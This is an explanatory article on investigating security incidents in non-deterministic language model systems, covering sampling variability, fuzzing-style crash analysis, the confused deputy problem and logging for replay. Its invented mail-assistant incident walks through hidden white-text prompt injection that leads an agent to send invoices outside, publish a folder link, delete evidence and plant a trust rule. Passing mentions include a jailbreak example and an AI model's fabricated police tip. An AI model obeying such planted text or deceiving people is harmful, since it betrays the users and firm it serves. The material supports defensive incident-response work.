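# Classifying and recovering from security failures in non-deterministic language model systems

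## What a language model system is and why its behaviour varies

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes what text is likely to come next. It cannot open a mailbox or issue a refund on its own; ordinary software around it does that. A language model system consists of the model and the software, instructions, data sources, memory and tools around it. An agent is a language model system that chooses and carries out actions through tools over several steps.

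Security failures in language model systems are hard to investigate because they may not repeat. A program that crashes on a bad file will usually crash on it again, so an engineer can study the failure. But a language model system can leak a document in response to a hostile message, then produce a harmless summary when given the same message an hour later. Engineers call a system non-deterministic when it can give different results on repeated runs with the same visible input. Much of this variation comes from other inputs that nobody was monitoring.

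### How one run proceeds

Suppose a user asks a mail assistant for a summary of the morning's messages. The surrounding software first assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives at a given step. The context usually includes the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools, notes saved to memory during earlier runs, and any documents found by searching the firm's files. The software then passes all of this to the model as one long sequence.

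The model then generates output one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The software parses this output, which is often a tool call, a request for other software to do something, such as fetch the unread mail. The software checks the request against the operator's rules, carries it out and adds the result to the context, and the model starts again on the longer text. This repeats until the model outputs a final answer or the software reaches a limit on steps. A run is one execution of the system on a task, from first input to last action.

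Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on variability in agents, write one round of this loop as

S_r → Y_r → A_r → O_r → S_(r+1)

where r counts the rounds. The state S covers the user's goal, the conversation so far, memory and retrieved material, the available tools and the outside environment, down to the time on the clock. Y is the model's output, A the action that the software parses from it, and O the observation that comes back. The context is only the part of S that the software writes out for the model. O depends on the action and also on the environment at that moment: the same search of the same mailbox returns something else after lunch.

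### Random sampling and temperature

At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores z into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can usually choose. A low T concentrates the probability on the top-scoring token, and a high T spreads it out. A component called the decoder then picks the next token, in most cases by a random draw from these probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy case in which a customer-support agent has four possible next tokens, each standing for an action:

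| Next action | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

The model and its scores are the same in all three columns. At T = 1 the agent escalates in about one run out of five, though looking up the order is clearly the most likely action. A higher temperature increases the least likely action the most, with denial rising from about one run in a thousand to about eight in a hundred. The rare actions matter most to a defender, and a temperature chosen to make prose livelier can change how often they occur. Many decoders also discard the least likely tokens before sampling, which removes some rare outputs altogether.

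A different token may only change the phrasing of a chatbot's reply, but in an agent the difference can spread, because each token joins the context for the next one and each finished output can become an action. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a data agent whose database query selects customers with status "active" in one run and "active" or "pending" in another. Those few tokens change which customers the agent retrieves, so the rest of the run starts from different information.

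The decoder gets its random numbers from an algorithm that produces the same numbers whenever it starts from the same value, called the seed. If an engineer fixes the seed, model, context, decoding settings and arithmetic, the run repeats exactly. Some commercial services let users set a seed, but Hydari and Iqbal point out that they may promise only best-effort repeatability because the underlying system can change.

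### Differences at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero should remove the variation, because most implementations then pick the top-scoring token every time instead of drawing one at random. They handle zero as a special case because the formula would otherwise divide by zero.

Outputs can still vary at temperature zero. The best-known demonstration is *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025. He gave an openly available model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and let it generate 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 went on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and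 8 as "New York City".

The same prompt can produce different text because computers round after each addition, so the order of a long sum affects its result. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 as 0, but 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) as 0.1. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the low-level routines on its graphics processors (GPUs) split up their sums. The token scores for one user's request therefore shift very slightly with how busy the server is. When two tokens nearly tie, this shift can change which one ranks higher, and the texts differ from that point on.

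A language model server gives repeatable outputs if every request reaching it is the same, but a user cannot control what other users send, so the same prompt can produce different outputs. Many engineers had attributed this variation to parallel processor cores finishing in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab argues against that explanation by showing that the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one GPU, gives the same result to the last bit.

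All 1,000 completions matched when the software used routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, but these routines were slower. On a much smaller model, Qwen-3-8B, 1,000 short requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 with the first repeatable version and 42 after one improvement. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a later project, LLM-42, which enforces repeatability only for the requests that need it, so the slowdown grows roughly with their share of the traffic. On this evidence, exact repetition is a solvable engineering problem, but customers of a hosted service have to wait for the provider to solve it.

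The Feynman test shows that two runs of the same prompt can diverge late and only rarely. Assuming independent runs, someone who tried the prompt ten times would have had about a 90% chance of never seeing the rarer birthplace. But the test used one model and one harmless question, and many of the 80 texts may have differed only trivially, so it doesn't show how often an attack would succeed on one run and fail on the next.

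*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) examined token probabilities across several GPUs, batch sizes, prompts and models. Numerical noise had a significant effect on probabilities between roughly 0.2 and 0.8 but hardly changed those close to 0 or 1. The effect could change the output at temperatures above zero as well as at zero. This suggests that an attack that almost always or almost never succeeds will look stable, while the outcome of a borderline attack can depend partly on other users' traffic.

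Perfect repeatability would make a failure much easier to study, but it would not make the system safer, because a hostile message that worked once would work every time.

### Changes to the model and to its surroundings

A provider can change the model or the system that serves it without any change to the customer's request, so a test on Thursday may run on a different model from the one that failed on Tuesday. Smaller changes can also matter. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists GPU models, driver versions and library updates among the things that can change low-level numerical behaviour, and a new version of the software framework can break repeatability even with a fixed seed.

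For an agent, though, the largest differences may come from changes outside the model rather than from arithmetic. A web page may change, a colleague may edit a document that the search step retrieves, or an earlier run may save a note to memory that then appears in the next run's context. A tool may also time out once, causing the surrounding software to follow a retry path it normally never takes. Hydari and Iqbal point out that in many of these cases the model call is not really repeated, because the model receives a different context. Repeating the call requires saving the original context and tool results and replaying them, since fixing the random seed does not stop external data, such as a database row, from changing.

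### Malformed prompts, injections and jailbreaks

Four kinds of troublesome input recur in what follows.

| Input | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed prompt | Input that breaks the system's expectations of form or size, with or without hostile intent | A user pastes a year of server logs into a box with room for one question |
| Direct prompt injection | Text, entered into the system by the attacker, that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions in place of the operator's or user's | A visitor tells a shop's chatbot to drop its instructions and print the staff discount codes |
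| Indirect prompt injection | Text with the same effect that arrives in content the system reads | A job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to approve it |
| Jailbreak | A prompt by which a user gets a model to produce what its training or rules forbid | A user wraps a request for bomb-making instructions in a scene from a novel |

The CV example comes from David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025. He explains that such attacks work because instructions and data reach the model in the same form and the model only computes the next token, so no security boundary separates what the operator wrote from what a stranger wrote. Developers can make a successful attack less likely by marking some text as data or training the model to give the operator's text priority. David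 C thinks it quite possible that the weakness will never be completely removed in the way that SQL injection could be.

These terms overlap in practice. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI, defines both prompt injection and jailbreaking partly as ways around a model's safeguards, and the chatbot visitor in the table could fit either term. The user's role helps distinguish a jailbreak, in which the user breaks the rules, from an indirect injection, in which the user is usually a victim and may have only asked for a summary.

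### The incident-response life cycle

Security teams had a routine for handling incidents long before language models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a widely used version, and its current edition is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). Teams prepare by setting policy, identifying the organisation's systems and risks, and putting safeguards and logs in place. To detect incidents, they look for suspicious events and decide whether these amount to an incident. They then contain the incident by stopping its spread, and remove its cause by eliminating the attacker's ways in and anything left behind that would let the attack continue. NIST calls this removal eradication. To recover, teams restore normal operation and confirm that it is normal. The 2012 edition showed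 the process as a circle with learning lessons at the end, at a time when most incidents were over in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so Nelson and colleagues want teams to pass on lessons as soon as they find them.

### An invented incident

This case and all its figures are invented. A small firm gives its accounts clerk a mail assistant. The assistant can read and search mail, open the firm's invoice folder, send messages, create sharing links, move messages to the bin and save rules to a memory that later runs will load. One morning the clerk asks it to summarise the unread mail.

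One of the messages comes from outside the firm and looks like a routine query from a supplier. It also contains instructions in white text on a white background, which the clerk would not see but which the software copies into the context with the rest. In the rounds that follow, the assistant:

1. sends three invoices to an outside address;
2. creates a public link to the invoice folder, which anyone holding the link can open;
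3. moves the supplier's message to the bin;
4. saves a rule to trust that sender in future.

This is an indirect prompt injection. The attacker never interacted directly with the assistant, the clerk made an ordinary request, and the message was well-formed mail. But the firm had let the assistant keep all its tools while it read mail from strangers, which David C advises against.

Each of the four actions began as a string of tokens that the model might have generated differently. In another run on the same message, the assistant might send the invoices and stop, refuse, or only summarise the supposed query. The firm can no longer repeat the original run just by asking for the same summary, because the message has left the inbox and the assistant's memory now holds a new rule.

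## What crash analysis and exploit analysis can and cannot contribute

Security engineers have a well-tested procedure for investigating programs that crash on bad input. It depends on reproducing the failure from the same input, which the firm in the invented incident cannot count on doing. Some of the steps still work on a language model system, and all of them work on much of the ordinary software around the model.

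### The classical procedure on one bug

Google's *Announcing OSS-Fuzz* (2016) describes how engineers found and fixed a bug in FreeType, a software library that displays text on over a billion devices. FreeType reads font files, including ones from the internet, so an attacker can try to harm a device with a malformed font. OSS-Fuzz tests open-source software by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of randomly generated inputs. A few hours after a change to FreeType's source code, one of these inputs caused a heap buffer overflow, in which the library read two bytes from outside the block of memory it was meant to use.

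OSS-Fuzz runs programs with a sanitizer, extra code that checks memory accesses and reports invalid ones. For one bug, the sanitizer's report gave the type of error, the function and the location, line 1556 of ttgxvar.c.

An engineer then needs to reproduce the crash. ClusterFuzz, the system that runs OSS-Fuzz's tests, automatically files a bug when it finds a reproducible result, according to the documentation for Google's Fuchsia operating system. Chromium's *Reproducing Crashes from ClusterFuzz* explains that a typical report includes both the original input and a smaller version, produced by ClusterFuzz, that still triggers the crash.

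Fuzzing can hit the same bug many times, so ClusterFuzz groups duplicates using the call stack, the chain of function calls active at the moment of the crash. Google's ClusterFuzz glossary defines a "crash state" as a signature generated from this stack, and the sample report in Chromium's documentation shows three stack entries. Two crashes with the same signature probably come from the same bug.

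Someone also has to judge whether an attacker could exploit the bug. The type of crash is a first indication. Abreu, Ivančić and colleagues report in *Reducing Time-To-Fix For Fuzzer Bugs* that Google rates a buffer overflow as critical and a failed assertion (the failure of a check that a programmer wrote into the code) as low severity.

To help developers write a patch, Google's software searches for the code change that introduced the crash. It runs the same input on older versions, narrowing the range each time, until it finds a version that crashes and a previous one that doesn't. Developers fixed bugs in Google's own code 2.23 times faster on average when they had this information.

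After the patch, the fuzzing software runs the input again. It marks the bug as resolved if the program no longer crashes, and reopens the bug if a developer closed it too early. In the FreeType case, OSS-Fuzz notified the maintainer, he fixed the bug, and OSS-Fuzz confirmed the fix, all in one day. Engineers still work this way. *Project Zero discloses 4 bugs in FreeType* (Coopersmith, 2026) lists four more bugs, which Google's vulnerability researchers published with technical analysis and inputs that reproduce them.

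### Exploits as programs for a "weird machine"

A crash shows that something went wrong, but an attacker usually wants more than a crash. Dullien's *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (2017) explains precisely how an attacker gets more.

Dullien starts from the machine the programmer intended to build, which has a set of states and rules for moving between them when an input arrives. The actual program simulates this machine on a general-purpose computer. Many possible contents of the computer's memory neither match a state of the intended machine nor occur as a harmless step between two such states. Dullien calls these weird states. Once a bug has put the computer into one, the program's normal code keeps running on memory contents it was not written for, and each new input has effects that nobody designed. The result is in effect a new computer, the weird machine,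 which the attacker programs by choosing inputs. An exploit is a program for this machine that violates a security property of the intended one.

Dullien's example is a small server that stores up to 5,000 pairs of a password and a secret, and returns a secret to anyone who sends its password. The security property is that an attacker can do no better than guess. One version of the server keeps its records in a linked list, where each record holds a password, a secret and the address of another record. Dullien allows the attacker to flip a single bit in memory:

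1. The attacker stores and retrieves records of his own until they sit next to the victim's record in a useful order.
2. He flips a bit that increases one stored address by one, so that the server reads the next record one cell out of line and treats one of his secrets as a password.
3. He sends that value. The server finds a match and frees the misaligned record, which overwrites the victim's password with the number 12.
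4. He sends 12 as the password and receives the victim's secret.

A second version keeps the pairs in a plain array. Dullien proves that the same bit flip gives the attacker no significant advantage there, because an attacker could get the same results without it by sending at most 10,000 extra messages. Whether a bug is exploitable can therefore depend on a choice of data structure that users never see. Dullien notes that even experts often misjudge exploitability, citing examples from the Sendmail mail server, the Apache web server and random bit flips in faulty hardware.

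Dullien's view that sending input is a form of programming carries over to prompt injection and describes the hostile mail in the invented incident quite well, but weird states are harder to find in prompt injection. When the assistant sent the invoices, its software was carrying out a valid tool call with valid arguments, just as it would if the clerk had asked for them. A sanitizer can detect a bad memory access because the limits of each memory block are known, but nobody has specified "summarise my unread mail" precisely enough to determine which of the model's outputs violate it.

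The attacker's job is different too. An attacker has to discover a weird machine's awkward instructions, but their effects are well defined. A hostile email to a language model can be in plain English, but its effect can change from run to run.

### The same steps on a language model system

Google had trouble with variable behaviour even in ordinary software. Its fuzzers also report inputs that make a program run too slowly, such as for more than 20 seconds. Running time varies between runs for unrelated reasons, and a search for the responsible change can identify one that added the last 5% before the limit when an earlier change had added far more. Abreu and colleagues stopped reporting search results for these bugs after developers complained. Most failures of a language model system are more like these slowdowns than like buffer overflows.

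The first problem is detecting the failure. In the invented incident, the mail server accepted the invoices and the file service created the link. Every tool call succeeded, so an engineer who searches the logs for errors will find none. The engineer needs a rule to check the actions against, such as "no invoice goes to an outside address unless the clerk asked for it". This rule is a security property in Dullien's sense, a statement about sequences of states, inputs and outputs, and the firm has to write it before software can check it.

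Suppose the engineer recovers the message from the bin and gives it to a copy of the assistant that cannot reach the real mail server, and the copy produces a harmless summary. This doesn't rule out the message as the cause, because the original run may have had a different context or sampled different tokens. Some crashes in conventional software are also hard to reproduce. For one kind of crash, Chromium's instructions are to run the fuzzer for up to an hour and "wait and hope". Chromium treats this as an exception, but it is normal for an agent's failures to be this hard to reproduce.

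There is also no faulty line of code. The function that sends mail worked correctly, and the model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, none of which an engineer can identify as the mistake. The engineer can still compare versions of the system, for example before and after the firm changed the model or gave the assistant a new tool. But each comparison is between two success rates, so the engineer may blame a small change that pushed the rate over some limit, as with the slow programs.

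Grouping by call stack fails as well, because the software runs the same functions when it sends any mail, hostile or not. The text doesn't provide a natural grouping either, because one message can cause different actions in different runs, and two messages with no words in common can cause the same action.

Exploitability is in one respect easier to judge for a model with tools than for a memory bug. With a memory bug, it is hard to work out what an attacker could compute on a machine that nobody has programmed before. For a model with tools, David C says to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to those tools. The firm could have listed everything in the attack by reading the assistant's permissions.

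Three techniques remain useful with some changes:

- **Minimising the input.** The engineer can delete parts of the message and see whether the rest still works, which may show that the white text alone is enough. But one trial no longer decides. If the full message succeeds in three runs out of ten, a shorter version that is just as effective will still fail on a single trial 70% of the time, so he has to run each version repeatedly.
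- **Tracing untrusted data to a sensitive action.** Engineers have long followed outside input through a program to see whether it can reach a dangerous function. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, describe a vulnerability with such a path through a model: an attacker's prompt influences the arguments of a tool call, no check constrains them, and the software passes them to an interface that executes commands. The trace is exact up to the model and again after it. Inside the model, any part of the context may affect any later token, so the safe assumption is that everything generated after the model reads a stranger's mail is untrusted.
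- **Regression tests.** The firm should save the message and run it after every change to the system. A single harmless result proves little, and neither does a long series on one wording if the attacker can rephrase.

That last problem also occurs in ordinary software. Abreu and colleagues describe a program that crashes when its input contains a certain key name. If a developer renames the key, the old test input no longer crashes the program and the bug is automatically marked as fixed, although the same fault remains under the new name.

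### SQL injection and the confused deputy

A patch usually removes a memory bug for good, and engineers might hope for something similar against prompt injection. SQL injection is the obvious precedent. SQL is a language for querying databases, and a careless website builds its queries by pasting in whatever the user types. A page that looks up a customer might use this query:

SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '[user's text]'

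If the user types `' OR '1'='1`, the quotation mark ends the name early and the rest becomes part of the command. The condition is now true for every row, so the database returns every customer. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command with a placeholder for the name and supplying the user's text separately. The database always treats that text as a name and never as an instruction, so here it searches for a customer called `' OR '1'='1` and finds none.

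According to David C, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites, because a decade of breaches led to better tools and defaults. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* lists Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the victims. David C fears that prompt injection will cause a similar wave of breaches, but without a complete remedy. A model has no equivalent of the slot that a parameterised query reserves for data, so he prefers to compare it to a "confused deputy" that is "inherently confusable".

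The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about a computer service company. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the company gave it permission to write to that directory, which also held the billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and named it as his debugging output file. He didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed it, and the company lost its billing data.

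Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, the company and the customer, and could not specify which one it was using for a given write. His remedy is a capability, a reference that identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The company gives the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and each customer supplies one for the output file. A customer who has no capability for the billing file cannot make the compiler write there. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk later formally define what it means for a program to be free of confused deputy attacks and relate this to how information flows through the program.

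Hardy's remedy works because a programmer decides in advance which capability each write uses, and no customer can change that code. Suppose the firm in the invented incident gives its mail assistant two capabilities, one for acting on the clerk's behalf and one for handling strangers' mail. If the model chooses between them, the hostile message can influence the choice. David C's claim holds up well here, at least for current models. It rests on how they work, not on a proof, and he says only that there is "a good chance" it will stay true.

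The claim is weaker for the system as a whole, because ordinary software can make the choice instead. David C himself recommends safeguards of this kind, and cites the rule that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. The assistant would then lose the ability to send invoices or create links as soon as it opened a stranger's mail. The model could still generate the tool call, but the software would block it every time. This removes the risk of those actions, provided the software enforces the rule correctly.

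Even then, the hostile message could make the assistant give the clerk a false summary, perhaps with the attacker's bank details in it, and the clerk might act on it. The rule also makes agents much less useful, since many people want one precisely so that it can read a message and then take action. The Record reports that the rule's author acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". A firm can therefore prevent specific harms by giving up specific functions, but it cannot keep every function and prevent those harms by patching the model. David C says that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

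### Ordinary bugs in the software around the model

The classical procedure still applies to the software that runs a model, which has faulty lines like any other software. One example is a bug in vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, that GitLab's *CVE-2026-44222* (2026) dates to May 2026. Some models accept pictures as well as text, and special markers in the input show where a picture belongs. An attacker types these markers into a text message without attaching a picture. vLLM counts the markers, looks for the picture's dimensions in an empty list and hits an error that no code handles. In some deployments the process then exits, and capacity stays reduced until someone restarts it.

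OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3409* (2026), another entry for the same bug, contains nearly everything a classical investigator could want: the error message, the sequence of function calls, the code that fails, a short request that triggers the crash and the version that fixed it, 0.20.0. The crash happens while vLLM works out positions in the input, before the model picks a token, so random sampling plays no part. The cause resembles prompt injection, because the software treats a user's text as control markers. But a programmer can prevent this crash by adding a check for an empty list.

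Other crashes in vLLM need only a malformed request. GitLab's *CVE-2025-48942* (2025) describes one in which an invalid description of the desired output format shuts down the server. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54234* describes one in which a crafted pattern of several requests makes the sampling software produce a token that isn't in the model's vocabulary, which crashes the engine for all clients. To reproduce this crash, an engineer has to save the whole pattern, since no single request is enough.

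Shifat and colleagues looked at how common such weaknesses are. They collected 295 security advisories that GitHub, the code-hosting site, published between January 2025 and January 2026 and that contained keywords related to language models. An advisory describes a vulnerability in a software package and usually labels it with one or more entries from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard list of programming weaknesses. These were the ten most frequent labels:

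| Weakness | Count |
|---|---|
| Code injection: input becomes program code | 24 |
| Unsafe deserialization: loading a data file can run code hidden in it | 22 |
| Command injection | 22 |
| Operating-system command injection | 19 |
| Cross-site scripting: input becomes code in a web page | 19 |
| Path traversal: a file name leads outside the permitted folder | 18 |
| Inefficient text-matching patterns | 14 |
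| Allocating resources without limits | 12 |
| Uncontrolled resource consumption | 11 |
| SQL injection | 11 |

Every item on this list is older than language models. SQL injection is still on it because a complete remedy protects only the developers who use it. Shifat and colleagues found no evidence of new weaknesses in the code itself specific to language models.

They also classified a random sample of 100 advisories using a list of risks for language model applications from OWASP, a software security foundation. Of these, 44 involved the supply chain, meaning outside components and tools, 20 involved giving a model too much power to act, and 18 involved prompt injection. Thirty-seven fitted more than one category, so an old weakness and a prompt injection can be parts of the same attack. For example, a model might pass an attacker's text to a tool with a command injection bug.

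These counts need some caution. Of the 295 advisories, 35 concern packages that have little to do with language models, although the researchers left these out of the sample of 100. Advisory writers must also choose labels from an existing list, so they may file a new kind of weakness under a familiar name. More importantly, advisories cover flaws in published packages, so the invented incident, in which the firm connected working parts in a dangerous way, would probably never produce one. The study therefore shows that ordinary bugs are common in this software, but not whether they cause more harm than prompt injection.

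Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*. They classed 81.5% of 529 vulnerabilities from 77 projects as traditional and 18.5% as specific to language models. The second group includes unsafe deserialization of model files, which Shifat and colleagues count as an established weakness, so the exact split depends on the definition. An investigator should check for an ordinary bug first, because finding one may allow a complete fix.

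### Replacements for the classical steps

Where the failure does depend on the model's output, the investigator has to adapt each step:

| Classical step | What it assumes | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the crash | A failure stops the program or triggers a sanitizer | Write rules about permitted actions and check each run against them |
| Reproduce it | The same input gives the same failure | Restore the original context, run it many times and report a rate |
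| Minimise the input | One trial shows whether a shorter input still works | Run each shorter version repeatedly |
| Group duplicates by call stack | One bug leaves one signature | Group runs by what the system did and how untrusted text led to it |
| Judge exploitability | An expert can work out what the corrupted program could do | Assume the attacker controls the model's output and list what its tools allow |
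| Find the faulty line | A specific piece of code is wrong | Trace untrusted text to the action and look for a missing check or an unnecessary permission |
| Patch the code | The patch removes the weakness | Limit the possible actions in ordinary software and accept that the model can still be misled |
| Run the same input again | One pass confirms the fix | Run the original and reworded versions many times |

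## Keeping the records needed to reconstruct a run

A failed run may never repeat, so anything the software did not save at the time is probably gone. In *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, Saul (2026) draws on his experience leading an Amazon Web Services team that helps customers respond to security incidents. He reports that customers lack logs of prompts and outputs, histories of model versions and traces of their agents' decisions, and he warns that these records will not exist unless they are collected before an incident.

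### What to save

An investigator needs to see what the model received at each step, what it generated and what the surrounding software then did.

| Record | What the software should save |
|---|---|
| Context | The exact text the model received at every step, with a label for the origin of each part |
| Model output | The raw text, before other software parses or shortens it |
| Model and settings | The exact model version, temperature, seed and other decoding settings, and the version of the surrounding software |
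| Retrieved documents | The text as the model received it, the original file, its source and author, and the search query |
| Tool calls | The arguments, the full result or error, any retries, and the times |
| Memory | Every entry that the run loaded or saved, and the run that first wrote it |
| Identity and permissions | The agent's account and credentials, the person it was acting for, and its permissions at that moment |

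The forensics chapter of the CoSAI framework similarly recommends preserving system prompts (the operator's standing instructions), raw outputs, traces of tool calls and snapshots of embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, and many search steps retrieve the documents whose numbers are closest to those of the query. Without a snapshot, an investigator may be unable to tell why a planted document ranked first during the incident, because documents added later change the ranking.

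The software should save copies rather than links, since someone may edit or delete the original. It should also save text in the form the model received. In the invented incident, a screenshot of the supplier's message would look harmless because the instructions were written in white text on a white background.

Each record also needs a run number and a step number, because the mail server, the file service and the model service may each keep a separate log. An engineer matching entries by time alone will struggle if two runs overlapped. A NIST report lists fragmented logging across distributed infrastructure among the main obstacles to monitoring AI systems, according to ExecutiveGov's summary, *NIST Report Examines Barriers to Monitoring AI Systems*.

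Saving every context in full is wasteful, because each one repeats most of the one before. Suppose a run starts with 10,000 tokens of context and each later step adds 2,000. Twenty full contexts come to 580,000 tokens, but the first context and the nineteen additions come to only 48,000. The shorter log is enough to rebuild every context if the software only adds text. If an agent also summarises or drops old text when the context gets too long, as some do, the log has to include those edits.

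### Replaying a run and running the model again

An investigator can use these records in two ways. In a replay, the investigator feeds the saved model outputs to a copy of the surrounding software and supplies the saved tool results instead of making real tool calls. The model doesn't run, so random sampling and rounding don't affect the replay. In a re-execution, the investigator restores the saved context and runs the model on it again.

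For the invented incident, a replay would show which output contained the request for a public link, how the software parsed it and which checks it passed. The firm could also use a replay to see whether a new rule would have stopped the first invoice. If it would have, the replay is valid only up to that point, because the model would then have received an error instead of a confirmation, and nobody knows what it would have generated next. A replay also can't show how likely the attack was to succeed, and it is only as reliable as the records.

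A re-execution shows what could happen. If a copy of the assistant sends the invoices again, the firm knows that this model can do so in this context. If the copy only writes a harmless summary, that one result proves little, so the firm needs repeated trials. But no number of new runs can prove what the original run did. Even if the attack succeeded in 99 out of 100 re-executions, it could have failed in the original run.

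An investigator can also combine the methods by running the model again with the saved tool results, so that changes in the outside world don't affect the new run. This works until the model makes a tool call that the original run didn't. That call has no saved result, so the investigator has to stop or use a test copy of the tool.

Some model services return the probability of each token, which is worth saving as well. If these are the probabilities that the decoder sampled from, their product is the probability of the exact output Y:

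P(Y | context) = Π_i p(y_i | context, y_1, …, y_(i−1))

This is a lower bound on the probability of the action at that step, because the model could have requested the same action in different words. It gives some idea of whether the original run was a fluke, even if the provider has since withdrawn the model.

Most of this has to be ready before an incident. In his abstract for the NIST workshop where Saul spoke, Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity argued that investigations "collapse" without a "reproducibility envelope" captured in advance (NIST, *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*, 2026).

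### What NIST's workshop found

NIST held the workshop on 14 May 2026 and published its findings in November as Internal Report 8621. More than 400 people from government, industry, academia and other groups took part, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains that "SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI.

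ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that incidents are difficult to reproduce because outputs vary. It also reports that traditional monitoring of networks, endpoints (the computers and phones that people use) and identities may miss prompt injection, changes in a model's behaviour and unauthorised actions by agents.

In the invented incident, network monitoring would show the assistant connecting to the firm's usual mail server, endpoint monitoring would show no unfamiliar program, and identity monitoring would show the correct account using permissions the firm had given it. An unusual recipient or a public link might still trigger an alert, but none of these tools would record the text that led to the action.

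Participants recommended "reasoning-layer telemetry", meaning records of activity inside the AI system that conventional tools may not detect. For an agent, these would include the context and output at each step. Some models also write out their reasoning before they act. This reasoning is worth saving, but it is generated text like any other output and may not give the real cause of the action.

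These findings are practitioners' judgments, not measurements of how often investigations fail, and some of the speakers work for companies that sell security services. The speakers differed on how much has to change. Lambros thought each phase of the usual incident-response routine has a specific weakness that agents make worse, while Saul called the work the same planning cycle applied to new assets. Both wanted firms to collect evidence in advance, so the disagreement barely affects what a firm should log.

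NIST may update its log-management guide, SP 800-92, to cover AI systems. MeriTalk reports that the road map sets no deadlines, so for now firms will have to decide for themselves which records to keep.

NIST, NSA and CISA's official guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), includes practices for securing monitors and for collecting, retaining and analysing evidence. But it is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. Its central definition covers only actions that neither the operator nor an attacker directed, which excludes actions that result from prompt injection (National Law Review, *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*). The invented incident fits better under "AI under attack", a category in Raunak and Cihon's *AI Incident Management* (2026) that lists prompt injection as its first example.

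### Privacy, cost and retention

A complete log of a mail assistant's runs contains a copy of much of the mailbox, including names, bank details and private messages. MeriTalk reported that workshop participants recognised this conflict between keeping evidence and protecting sensitive information. The firm has to restrict access to the log at least as tightly as access to the mail.

There are several ways to store less:

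- **Redaction.** Software can replace names and account numbers with placeholders. The saved context is then no longer what the model received, and a careless filter may remove part of the attacker's text.
- **Hashes.** A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a text. It can confirm that a message recovered later is the one the model read, but nobody can recover the message from it.
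- **Sampling.** Saving one run in a hundred may be enough to measure average speed or quality. If an attack happens in only one run, there is a 99% chance that the firm has no record of it.
- **Different periods for different records.** The firm can keep tool calls, identities and hashes for a long time and delete the full text sooner, unless someone suspects an incident.

Keeping different records for different periods seems the best compromise for a small firm, because the records it keeps longest take up little space and still show which actions the assistant took. Every decision about what to log and how long to keep it should trace back to a concrete question that someone will need to answer during an incident, a useful test described in Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*.

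Saul recommends keeping the full text long enough to cover the mean time to detect an incident. That is a sensible minimum, but some incidents may take much longer to detect. If a firm detected four incidents after 5 days each and a fifth after 80, the mean would be 20 days, and a log kept for only 20 days would have lost the evidence of the fifth.

An incident may go undetected or undisclosed for months. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, reports that a fabricated tip from one of Anthropic's models to Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and that OpenAI notified Australia of a breach 84 days after it happened. An organisation that first learns of an incident from such a notice needs logs from about three months earlier. But much of the evidence expires within days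 unless someone deliberately preserves it, according to Wise's *When an AI Agent Is the Suspect*, published by Zenity.

### What a customer of a hosted model cannot obtain

A firm that rents only the model can save most of the listed records itself, because its own software assembles the context and carries out the tool calls. It usually can't save the model's weights (its learned numbers), find out which other requests shared the server at the time, or keep an old version running after the provider withdraws it. The firm could therefore replay the run exactly from its records but might never be able to re-execute it on the same model.

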